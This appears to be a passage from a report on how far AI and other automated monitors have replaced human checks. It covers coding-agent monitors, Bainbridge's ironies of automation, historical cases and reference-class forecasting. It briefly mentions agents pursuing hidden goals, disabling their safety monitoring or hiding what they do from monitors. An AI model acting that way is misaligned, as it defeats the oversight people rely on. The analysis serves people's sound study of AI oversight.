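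Auto mode is practical even if few of its alerts are real, because people don't have to read them. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer method, so most false alarms use only a little computing time. Banks similarly keep the cost of false alarms low by texting the cardholder. But when a monitor flags an agent for possibly pursuing a hidden goal, asking the agent to try again won't show whether it is, so somebody has to investigate. A monitor used for this needs a very low false-alarm rate, like the one OpenAI's session monitor seems to have.

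### Bainbridge's irony and the lapse of human review

Companies often answer doubts about AI monitors by promising that a person will handle the difficult cases. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is harder than it sounds in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about the operators of automated industrial plants. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to step in when something unusual goes wrong. But operators who no longer run the plant lose practice and know less about what it is doing. Better automation leaves them less prepared for its failures.

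Bainbridge also doubted that people could monitor a machine just by watching it. Even a motivated person cannot pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, and someone has to notice when the alarms stop working.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". A developer using an agent has to do their own work and supervise the agent at the same time. After many harmless requests, they stop reading closely. They begin to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes the automatic tests. As the agent writes more of the code, the developer also knows less about it, which makes faults harder to find.

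Anthropic's experiment supports the claim that attention fades, at least among paid testers within a single session. Evidence for a lasting loss of skill is less direct. Some of it comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, and some from developers' accounts of their own experience.

Human oversight can therefore lapse while the official procedure stays the same. A company could truthfully say that a person had approved every risky command, even if that person would have approved almost anything. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to do so. They propose judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, including a person in the process helps only if they catch problems and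 can act on them.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, distinguish the oversight an AI company needs from the oversight it achieves. Automating AI research could widen the gap between the two by producing more experiments and code than people can review. Automation would also free some of human researchers' time, but a company might spend that time on faster development. AI monitors could narrow the gap if they check work more thoroughly or cheaply than people do. To find out which effect is larger, Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how researchers spend their time and look back at how many faults their reviews missed.

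Proposals differ on how to use the remaining human reviewers. Anthropic's approach is to stop asking them about routine commands, which should leave them more attention for plans and high-stakes changes. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate pauses at important points, and employers to rotate reviewers and help them maintain their skills. A company could do both. Removing routine requests reduces fatigue, but it also gives users fewer chances to see what an agent is doing, which could worsen Bainbridge's problem when a difficult case arrives.

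Employers could test whether human review still works by occasionally planting a fake dangerous command, as Anthropic did with its testers. If reviewers approve most of the fakes, their approval of real commands offers little protection.

| Stage | AI monitors for coding agents | Automated alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Capability on a test | Caught 83% to 90% of overeager or planted dangerous actions in the companies' tests; far fewer in one outside stress test | Unknown for alignment alone; OpenAI reports meeting its intern-level target for AI research in general, by its own definition and measurements |
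| Performance in the field | Few false alarms; share of harmful actions missed in ordinary use unknown | Unknown |
| Permission to close items without human review | Yes, for most routine actions; people handle serious alerts | No at OpenAI, where people choose projects and judge results |
| Fewer human hours | Far fewer requests for approval; total hours of oversight unknown | Unknown |

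## Which signs separated working automation from hype

There are eleven cases, including AI monitors. The table lists each promise, how far it had got by December 2026 and how long that took.

| Case | Promise and date | Capability on a test | Performance in the field | Closes items alone | Fewer human hours | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion detection | 1988: detect intrusions and respond unsupervised | Good on known attacks only | Useful, many false alarms | Partial | No sign | About 15 years to products that block known attacks |
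| SOAR | 2010s: much less manual work | Unknown | Good on a few tasks | Partial | No sign | Becoming a feature of other products by 2023 |
| Spam filtering | No dated promise | High | Very high | Yes | Yes, for recipients | Unknown |
| AI agents in SOCs | From 2023: investigate alerts and reach a verdict | High in one easy test | Share of attacks missed unknown | Partial | Yes at one company; otherwise unknown | About 3 years to products that act alone |
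| CAD for mammograms | 1998: fewer overlooked cancers | Mixed | No gain in the US | No | No | No gain after 17 years |
| Deep learning for mammograms | 2021: safe screening with fewer readings | High | Detection up 29% | Yes for one product; no known use | 44% fewer readings; staffing unknown | 5 years from MASAI's start to permission |
| Card fraud | 1992: score payments before authorisation | High, judging by use | Good | Yes | Probably, per payment | Under 7 years to 260 million cards |
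| Money laundering | 2021: more crime found, fewer false alarms | 43% of cases passed by the best language model | Better at HSBC, by its own count | Partial | No sign | Unfinished after 5 years |
| Radiologists | 2016: AI better within 5 years, perhaps 10 | High on single findings | Mixed | Rare | No | Missed after 10 years |
| Auditors | 2015: AI performs 30% of audits by 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Not the audit opinion | Unknown | Impossible to score |
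| AI monitors | 2025: 10 to 15% of the agentic AI market by 2030 | 83 to 90% of harmful actions caught in companies' tests | Few false alarms, misses unknown | Yes, for routine actions | Fewer approvals; total unknown | 14 months to becoming Anthropic's default; forecast pending |

Only spam filtering has clearly reached all four stages, though card fraud detection may have too. To test the signs, we can sort the cases by result. Spam filtering, card fraud detection and the newer mammography software worked, meaning they took over human checks without any known loss of detection. Intrusion detection, SOAR, CAD, anti-money-laundering software and the forecast about radiologists fell short of their promises. The other three are too recent or too vague to judge.

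### Removing a human check

CAD and the newer mammography software are a good comparison because both were built for the same job. CAD gave radiologists marks to check after a full reading, while the rule for using the newer software in the MASAI trial removed most second readings. Spam filters also remove a check, because recipients no longer have to sort the messages. Intrusion detectors added a check by raising alerts about records that nobody had been reading.

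The exception is Falcon, which gave banks many new alerts but still succeeded because cardholders can settle most of them by text message. So whether software adds checks may matter less than whether paid staff have to do them. Removing checks can also lead to bad decisions. The triage system at Community Federal Savings Bank closed most alerts, including some that people should have seen.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on people working with AI. It compared performance using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) emphasises that much depended on whether the person or the AI was stronger.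 The combination did better than people alone when they were stronger than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54).

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. AI raised people's performance by 0.53 standard deviations, enough to move an average performer to about the 70th percentile if scores follow a bell curve. But people and AI together again did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results could test this, because most experiments never measured the AI by itself. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task.

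AI agents chose the papers and extracted the numbers for this update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. The experiments also use very different tasks and measures, including speed and creative quality. Part of the shortfall may be statistical, because luck tends to inflate the higher of two noisy scores.

Tests closer to monitoring gave similar results. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that combining human and AI judgments on oversight tasks gained only 0.4 percentage points over AI alone. The AI was wrong and people were right on 8.9% of items, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them could have gained at most 8.9 points. These results support removing the human check once software is clearly better, but an employer has to test both people and software to find out when that is.

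### Learning the truth about each decision

All three cases that worked have a source of corrections: disputed charges, users' spam reports or cancer registries. Security teams and money-laundering investigators mostly lack one.

Evidence that an automated system is not working well helps only if someone acts on it. Researchers used cancer records to show in 2007 and 2015 that CAD brought no clear gain in accuracy, but most American clinics were using it throughout that period. Merrill Lynch's own samples showed for more than three years that its threshold was causing it to miss suspicious activity.

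Economic theory gives two reasons to expect this sign to matter. In the model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), checking a machine's work costs more the longer the truth takes to emerge. A programmer learns of certain coding errors within milliseconds, but a bank may wait years to learn whether a customer was laundering money. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), data accumulation drives automation, and the share of tasks left to people declines as a power law. The last part of the process is therefore slow, even if machines eventually do everything. For example, if that share fell in proportion to one over the square root of time, halving the share reached after 10 years would take another 30 years.

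Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, applied a related idea to 17,951 tasks from an American government database of occupations. They asked how easily a developer could train AI on each task by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. An AI model gave every task that needs no physical work eight scores from 1 to 10, including how easily someone can verify the result and how often feedback arrives. The researchers then converted the average into an index:

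index = (average score − 1) / 9 × 100

Tasks that require a body scored zero. Credit authorisers and checkers scored 70.5, among the ten highest occupations, and power plant operators also ranked high. Two other AI models produced nearly the same ranking. But the researchers did not compare the ranking with jobs that AI has taken over, so the index applies the theory without testing it.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people need feedback too. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in studies where participants learned whether their decisions had been right. When the AI explained its advice, results were better than either partner alone if participants also got feedback, and worse if they did not. People may need to see the AI fail before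 they learn which explanations to distrust. The studies differed in other ways, so this remains tentative.

### Trials in normal operation

MASAI measured cancers found, false alarms and the number of readings in the same trial, so a clinic can see what it gains and loses by dropping second readings. But a trial helps buyers only if it tests the way they work. The English trial of CAD also measured detection with fewer readers, but its good result was of little use to American clinics because they normally had only one reader.

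Such a trial is also not necessary for success. Falcon and spam filters spread without a well-known one, probably because their owners could measure results every day.

Medical AI often reaches the market without a registered trial. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for evidence on every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials, and companies sponsored 32 of those trials. Three of the trials measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as deaths. In radiology, only three of 1,059 devices had a registered trial. The search relied on trial numbers in the agency's summaries, so it probably missed some later or foreign trials, but only a great many missed trials would change the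 conclusion.

The Epic Sepsis Model shows how widely a poor tool can spread. More than half of American hospitals deployed it to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital patients. Alerts on a random 18% of patients would have caught about 18% of sepsis cases, and the model caught 33%, less than twice as many.

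### The cost of misses and the way buyers pay

Missed card fraud costs little more than the payment, and banks bear much of that loss. A missed spam message usually wastes a few seconds. The damage from an undetected intruder and the fines for missed money laundering have no such limit. A limit on the harm from a miss is therefore a sign of working automation that fits most of the cases.

Some automation has succeeded or been adopted even where the harm from a mistake had no clear limit. A missed cancer on a mammogram can be fatal, yet the MASAI trial of AI-supported screening succeeded, though a radiologist read every exam. Anthropic made its classifier for monitoring coding agents the default, even though a coding agent can do expensive damage. Companies may accept an open-ended risk more readily when the alternative is a user who approves almost everything.

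Payment for results is harder to test, because none of the eleven cases clearly had it. Falcon came closest, since banks bought it to reduce their own losses. The evidence on payment for *use* is better. *Benefits and challenges in implementation of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a position statement from the World Endoscopy Organization, cites CAD's use on over 80% of American screening mammograms as an example of how insurance payment drives adoption. But CAD is as much a warning as a model, because Medicare's fee helped it spread without any gain in accuracy.

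In Japan, software that helps doctors find growths during a colonoscopy (a camera examination of the bowel) spread very slowly while no insurer paid extra for it, according to *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy Practice in Japan*. The country's public insurer announced a payment in February 2024. *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* reports that American health systems also cite lack of payment as a barrier to AI outside imaging.

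Payment for a tool better predicts how widely people will use it than whether it works. In *Paying for artificial intelligence in medicine*, Parikh and Helmchen (2022) warn that a fee per use can lead to overuse. Their alternatives include rewarding better outcomes and paying for new tools only for a limited time.

### Claims with a task, a baseline and a number

A precise claim is easier to disprove, but it is not more likely to be true. Before seeing the results, MASAI's researchers stated the largest rise in interval cancers they would accept, which made their claim easy to check. HSBC's claim also names a task, a baseline and numbers, but nobody outside the bank can verify it. The audit forecast gave a percentage and a date but did not define "performed by AI".

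Studies of technology forecasts support a similar distinction. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were more accurate than qualitative methods, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range forecasts. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

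Hinton's forecast fits that pattern if AI eventually does most scan reading. But Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters overestimated the time required as often as they underestimated it. The missed deadlines in forecasts about radiologists and audits may therefore make forecasting in general look worse than it is.

Carie Mullins, who co-wrote that paper, had studied past forecasts for the US Defense Department in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), that study warned against forecasts without dates, measures or testable events. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that a panel judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely, and that the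 results varied widely between fields.

### Permission to close items

Permission is the third stage, so it cannot be an early sign that software will reach it. Permission might still predict that people will spend fewer hours on the work. Spam filtering supports that idea, and card fraud probably does too. Community Federal is a counterexample, because the OCC ordered the bank to employ enough trained staff after its software closed the wrong alerts.

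Permission can also go unused. Blake (2026) reports in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* that Vara's certificate applies in 32 European countries, but no screening programme is known to rely on it yet.

Other official decisions can be mistaken for permission. In June 2026 the Food and Drug Administration gave "breakthrough" status to First Read, an Aidoc product that drafts text for chest X-ray reports, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). That status can speed up a device's review, but it does not authorise its sale or its use to report scans without a doctor.

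### Adaptive opponents and test accuracy

An adaptive opponent does not by itself prevent automation, though people often blame slow progress in security on attackers who change their methods. Card thieves and spammers also change theirs, yet software handles most of their attempts alone. Radiologists still read nearly all scans, even though tumours do not try to evade detection. Adaptation is a greater problem when defenders seldom learn what they missed, as in a security operations centre (SOC).

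High accuracy on tests is a poor guide to adoption. CheXNet detected pneumonia better than a panel of radiologists in 2017 but did not replace them. The Epic Sepsis Model was widely adopted even though it missed most sepsis cases.

Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* makes a broader comparison between what AI can do and what people use it for. In computing and mathematical jobs, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but actual use of Claude covered only 33%. Anthropic suggests that legal limits, special software and the need for human verification explain part of the gap. The 33% excludes other companies' models, so total use was higher.

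Actual use also matched official job projections slightly better than theoretical capability did. For every ten percentage points of additional coverage, the US government's projected job growth to 2034 was 0.6 points lower. Theoretical capability alone showed no such relationship. These projections may be wrong.

### Automation scores and later employment

Frey and Osborne's risk scores for 702 occupations can be tested against actual job gains and losses. Coelli and Borland (2019) judged the predictions far from accurate after six years. *Oops, the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022), from the American technology think tank ITIF, compared the scores with employment from 2013 to 2021. Occupations with higher scores did tend to do worse, but the correlation was only 0.26, so the scores accounted for about 7% of the variation. Insurance underwriters, who check applications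 for bad risks, were among the occupations Frey and Osborne rated most at risk, but their number grew by 16.4%.

Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, compared automation-risk scores with changes in employment in 70 occupations from 2019 to 2024. Employment fell by an average of 3% in high-risk occupations and 6% in moderate-risk ones, while low-risk occupations did better. The high-risk group fell less than the moderate-risk group largely because the number of fashion models rose by 131% and the average gives every occupation equal weight. Without fashion models, the high-risk group would also have fallen by about 6%. The scores had some value, since telemarketing jobs fell by 51%. But the 70 occupations were not a random sample, because they came from lists of the jobs most and least suited to AI.

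None of these tests isolates monitoring work. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) comes closer by separating tasks that produce something from tasks that judge whether it is right. Across 335 white-collar occupations, those with more evaluating, monitoring, inspecting and coaching grew faster from 2019 to 2025 (correlation 0.41). The relationship is stronger than the one ITIF found for Frey and Osborne's scores, and it points towards more monitoring jobs. But AI may not be the reason, because occupations with more production work had been growing more slowly since 2012, with no clear change after 2022, and much of the difference was between broad groups of occupations.

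Gan also shows how cheaper production can create a shortage of checking. Let m be the share of outputs that software can check mechanically, and c the fraction of the remaining outputs that people have time to check:

share of outputs checked = m + (1 − m) × c

If software checks 20% of an organisation's outputs and staff check half of the rest, 60% are checked. If AI then doubles the number of outputs and the number of staff stays the same, staff can check only a quarter of the rest, and the total falls to 40%. The organisation must hire more people, automate more of the checking or accept more unchecked work. The problem disappears if software can do all the checking, as spam filters nearly do.

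### Signs a forecaster could see in advance

A forecaster could have looked for three of the signs before any results came in. CAD's instructions already called for radiologists to read each exam before using it, and cardholders were disputing charges before banks bought Falcon. The likely consequences of a miss were also fairly clear in most cases.

| Case | Removes a human check | Truth about decisions comes back | Cost of a miss is limited and someone bears it | Result |
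|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filtering | Yes | Yes | Yes | Worked |
| Card fraud | No, but customers settle many alerts | Yes | Yes | Worked |
| Deep learning for mammograms | Yes | Yes | No | Worked |
| CAD | No | Yes | No | Fell short |
| Intrusion detection | No | Rarely | No | Fell short |
| SOAR | On a few tasks | Rarely | No | Fell short |
| Money laundering | Rarely | Rarely | No | Fell short |
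| Radiologists | Rarely | For some diagnoses | No | Fell short |
| AI agents in SOCs | If they may close alerts | Rarely | No | Undecided |
| AI monitors | Yes, for routine approvals | For some mistakes | No | Undecided |

Every case that worked had at least two of these signs, and no case that fell short had more than one in full. AI monitors have one in full, which puts them closer to the cases that fell short, although they were allowed to act alone much faster than most of the other systems.

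Forecasters can also see early how buyers pay and how a claim is worded, but these cases give little reason to rely on either as a sign of success. Trial results arrive much later; MASAI enrolled its first women in 2021 and reported final results in 2026. A forecaster can read the current rules on closing items, but usually cannot tell when a regulator or employer will change them.

The pattern in the table is neater than the evidence behind it. If partial answers count as "no", each sign matches seven of the eight settled results, and a column filled in by coin toss would do that well only about 3.5% of the time. But the signs were drawn from cases whose results were already known, and some entries could reasonably go the other way. Counting Falcon's text messages as removing a check would make that sign match all eight, while a stricter view of how quickly cancer registries provide corrections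 would weaken the match in the next column.

The cases also overlap. Intrusion detection and SOAR are used in the same workplaces, and three of the eight cases concern radiologists. Most are in the sample partly because they are famous, which favours bold promises and public failures over software that worked without attracting attention. A fair test would require choosing the signs first, applying them to a random sample of new monitoring products, and waiting several years for the results.

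## How to discount a forecast that AI will take over monitoring

Nobody has run that test, so employers, investors and regulators have to judge forecasts without it. They can discount a forecast by lowering its stated probability or pushing back its date, based on how similar forecasts turned out. Psychologists have a method for this, and planners of roads and railways have used it for more than twenty years.

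### The inside view and the outside view

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes how the psychologist Daniel Kahneman helped to write a new curriculum for Israeli high schools. Each member of the team wrote down how long the project would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the others had taken seven to ten years. The expert also thought this team was slightly weaker than average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

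The first estimates came from the inside view, in which people forecast from their own plan. The expert's second answer came from the outside view, which starts with a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to suggest how often such forecasts come true. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect statistics on past cases, which makes their forecasts too optimistic.

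Reference-class forecasting is a procedure for taking the outside view. The forecaster chooses a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison, finds out how those projects turned out, and places the new one among them. In practice, this means moving the best guess towards the class average and widening the range of uncertainty.

Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, distinguishes two causes of bad forecasts. One is optimism bias, which is honest self-deception. The other is strategic misrepresentation, which is deliberately overstating benefits to win approval or money. Forecasts about automated monitoring may suffer from both, since many come from engineers who believe in a product or from vendors who sell it. A buyer who starts from past outcomes doesn't need to know which cause is behind a particular forecast.

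### Evidence that reference classes improve forecasts

Britain's Treasury made the method compulsory for its large projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, examined 39 large British transport projects approved after that and completed before 2019. They went over budget by 5% on average, compared with 38% for 50 large public projects from the two decades before 2003. Park also looked at 68 American projects whose planners did not use the method. American officials set budgets that 70% of projects should have met, but only 53% did. British officials set budgets that 50% should have met, and 62% did.

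The 38% comes from an earlier study with a different mix of projects, and Park's sample leaves out projects that governments cancelled, which may have been the worst. Part of the improvement is automatic, because adding the average past overrun to every budget reduces the average overrun even if planners get no better at telling cheap projects from expensive ones. The British overruns still had a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, and one project cost 176% more than its budget. The method can correct a bias shared by a class of forecasts, but any single forecast remains very uncertain.

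*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared reference class forecasting with common alternatives on data from real projects, and found that it gave the best forecasts of both cost and time.

A forecasting tournament that the US government sponsored from 2011 to 2015 provides better evidence of cause and effect. One team randomly assigned some of its forecasters to at most an hour of training, which included how to use comparison classes. Each year the trained forecasters scored 6% to 12% better than the untrained on political and economic questions. The training also covered other techniques, but forecasts did better when the forecaster reported using a comparison class.

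### Choosing a class for AI monitors

Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view may fail to predict unprecedented outcomes, and that a good reference class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) adds that collecting valid data is the hardest and slowest part of the work. Kahneman thought there was often no single right class. According to Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), he suggested choosing several and looking at the statistics for all of them.

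The obvious reference class for forecasts about AI monitors is the eight monitoring cases with settled results, of which three (38%) worked. Another is the State of AI Report's own year-ahead predictions. This annual review has graded 69 of them, 33 (48%) as full hits and 13 as partial hits. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, tracks the most prominent public predictions. By August 2026 it had settled five, one of them (20%) as a hit.

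None of these is a fair sample. Most of the monitoring cases are famous, the State of AI Report grades its own predictions, and the Ledger looks for the most prominent claims, which are probably bolder than most. It would recently have been a bad mistake to discount confident claims about AI capability by half or more, even though rates between 20% and 48% might seem to justify that discount for every confident claim about AI.

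### Capability forecasts that were too low

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also expected too little. Company leaders expected slightly too much, and the progress they predicted in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

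Todd's forecast was bolder than most but still too cautious. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, and it seems to have solved a famous one, a Millennium Prize problem, in September. A reference class would not have helped the researchers, because no AI had solved such a problem before.

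Todd gives two reasons for his errors. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often predicted a rate halfway between the slower and faster trends, but the faster one continued. Second, he misread low test scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both double the score. Four doublings take a score from 2% to 32%, but someone who expected two more points each time would have predicted 10%.

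Other scorecards are more mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was almost exact on FrontierMath (40%, against a result of 40.7%) but 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario of extremely fast progress. They first estimated that actual progress was about 65% as fast as they had predicted, then raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026. At that pace, a milestone that the scenario placed two years away would take 32 months. Very bold forecasts can therefore come true late, but this delay is far too short to justify halving every claim about capability.

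Asking different experts may not help much either. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and specialists did about equally well on the short-run questions in a tournament that began in 2022. Neither group beat simple algorithms, which might, for example, extend a past trend.

### Forecasts about adoption and jobs

Prominent forecasts about jobs have more often been too bold. The misses listed in the Ledger include Hinton's forecast about radiologists and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's expectation that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Altman's forecast is vague enough that whether it missed is debatable, since programmers were already using coding agents that year.

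Forecasters on expert panels did better on this subject because most of them predicted no large effect on employment or GDP by now. Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* likewise finds that labour data barely show a shift of workers towards checking and oversight.

Forecasters were again too cautious about adoption, though not about jobs. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd puts the actual share at 5.7%. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached an annual rate of $100 billion by July. Employment hardly changed, which is compatible with faster adoption because an employee who uses AI for a task may still have to check the result, and may take on more tasks with the time saved.

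Reliability also helps explain the gap. A popular measure of AI progress is how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it with 50% reliability. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an estimate that this length falls to roughly a quarter if the model has to succeed 80% of the time. A model that completes two-hour tasks with 50% reliability would then reach 80% only on tasks of about half an hour. Unsupervised work usually needs a success rate much higher than 80%.

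### Why one flat discount is wrong

Forecasts about different stages have erred in different directions, so applying the same discount to all of them would make some worse. Halving a 95% forecast that AI monitors will do well on tests would cut it to 47.5%, even though the monitors already catch 83% to 90% of harmful actions in companies' own tests. Halving a 95% forecast that staff hours will fall might still leave it too high.

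| Stage | How past forecasts erred | Suggested adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability on a test | Recently too low, except for some of the boldest | Little or no discount; allow company leaders' short deadlines up to three times as long |
| Performance in the field | Often too high, because tests were easier than real work | Moderate discount unless field results include missed problems |
| Permission to close items without human review | Varied with who grants permission and who bears the loss | Depends on the employer, regulator and cost of a miss |
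| Fewer human hours | Prominent forecasts too high; cautious panels about right | Largest discount |

A flat discount is also easy to exploit. Park notes that planners may make their forecasts more optimistic if they know officials will correct them. A vendor who knows that buyers halve every claim likewise has a reason to double it. An estimate built from past outcomes depends less on the vendor's number.

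### A procedure

1. Restate the forecast as a claim with a date, a quantity and a way to check it.
2. Decide which of the four stages the claim requires.
3. Estimate the probability of each stage, assuming that the earlier ones have happened.
4. Adjust each estimate for the signs that separated working automation from hype, such as whether the employer learns about missed problems.
5. Multiply the estimates.

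The multiplication uses the chain rule of probability. If C stands for capability, F for field performance, P for permission and H for fewer human hours, then

P(C, F, P and H) = P(C) × P(F | C) × P(P | C, F) × P(H | C, F, P)

The vertical bar means "given". P(F | C), for example, is the chance that a system works in the field if it has done well on tests. A forecaster who enters the overall chance of permission rather than the conditional chance will include cases where the system fails its tests, and so count the risk of failure twice and get too low a result.

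Writing down all four estimates as well as their product helps if the forecast fails, because a reader can then see whether the forecaster misjudged the technology, the regulators or the workload.

### Worked example: alerts about AI agents in 2028

Suppose someone predicts that by the end of 2028 a leading AI company will close 90% of alerts about its own agents without human review, and that people will spend fewer hours on that work. The prediction includes a date and a quantity, but several of its terms still need definitions.

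"A leading AI company" can mean at least one of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A forecast worded this way is much more likely to come true than one about all three. If each company had an independent 25% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 58%. The true figure would be lower because the companies use similar technology, so their results are likely to be correlated.

"Alert" needs a more careful definition. If it includes the routine commands that Claude Code's auto mode blocks, the first part of the forecast has arguably come true already. It is more useful to count only alerts about possibly serious misconduct, such as an agent disabling its safety monitoring. OpenAI's session monitor seemed to produce about seven alerts of at least moderate severity a day, few enough for people to read.

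The claim should also include a standard of performance, since a company could close every alert by ignoring them all. The standard could be that rechecks of a random sample of closed alerts find no more missed problems than the staff would have missed. "Fewer hours" can mean fewer in the last quarter of 2028 than in the last quarter of 2026, including the time staff spend on rechecks and maintaining the monitor.

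The table applies the procedure with illustrative values. The third column assumes that companies grant permission much more easily. The last column also assumes that they respond by running many more agents, which makes a fall in hours less likely.

| | Illustrative values | Easier permission | Easier permission and many more agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does well on a test | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
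| Then does well in the field | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Then gets permission to close 90% of alerts | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Company closes 90% of alerts** | **40%** | **60%** | **60%** |
| Then people spend fewer hours | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| **Both parts come true** | **20%** | **30%** | **18%** |

With the illustrative values, the first part of the forecast has a probability of 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 40%, and the whole forecast about 20%. Raising the probability of permission from 0.6 to 0.9 lifts these to about 60% and 30%. But if easier permission also leads to many more agents, the probability of the whole forecast falls to 18%, slightly below the original 20%. Because the inputs are linked, a forecaster who changes one should reconsider those after it.

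Better test results barely raise the overall forecast, because even certainty about capability would lift it only from 20% to 21%. A new benchmark record should therefore hardly change an estimate of staff hours, unless it comes with evidence about field performance or permission.

Dropping the performance standard would make the first part of the forecast more likely, because a company might use an unproven monitor to close alerts automatically, as happened at Community Federal Savings Bank. In this example, the monitor has a 33.5% chance of failing one of the first two stages. If a company would go ahead anyway in 30% of those cases, the probability rises by about ten percentage points, to 50%.

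### Where the four inputs come from

The capability estimate has the most evidence behind it. Companies' tests show high detection rates, and recent forecasts of AI capability have mostly been too low. The estimate is below 1 because auto mode did poorly in the outside stress test, and because good tests are lacking for models that deliberately hide what they are doing.

Past cases give a rough starting point for field performance. Five earlier systems did well on at least some tests and have a known field record: spam filters, card-fraud software, the newer mammography software, intrusion detectors and radiology tools. The first three also did well in the field, while the results for the other two were mixed. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

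probability = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2) = (3 + 1) / (5 + 2) ≈ 57%

The example uses 0.7 instead, a judgement based on the fact that AI monitors already raise few false alarms in daily use. Even the 57% may be too high, because the main evidence that spam filters and card-fraud software would do well on tests is that they do well in the field.

All three systems that did well in the field are permitted to close at least some items alone, but no screening programme is known to use the mammography certificate yet. Laplace's rule puts the chance of permission for a similar system at 80% if that case counts as a success and 60% if it doesn't. A forecaster might start at 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, and then halve the odds because AI companies seldom learn about the problems their monitors miss and a serious miss could do damage without any clear limit. The odds would then be 1.5 to 1, or 60%. The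 cases support lowering the odds, but eight settled results are far too few to measure the effect of each sign, so the decision to halve them is a judgement.

The 0.5 for hours is almost entirely judgement, because it depends mainly on how fast the number of alerts grows. Let g be the growth in alerts from 2026 to 2028, s the share that people still read, and t the time each of those takes compared with an average alert in 2026. If people read every alert in 2026, then

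hours in 2028 / hours in 2026 = g × s × t

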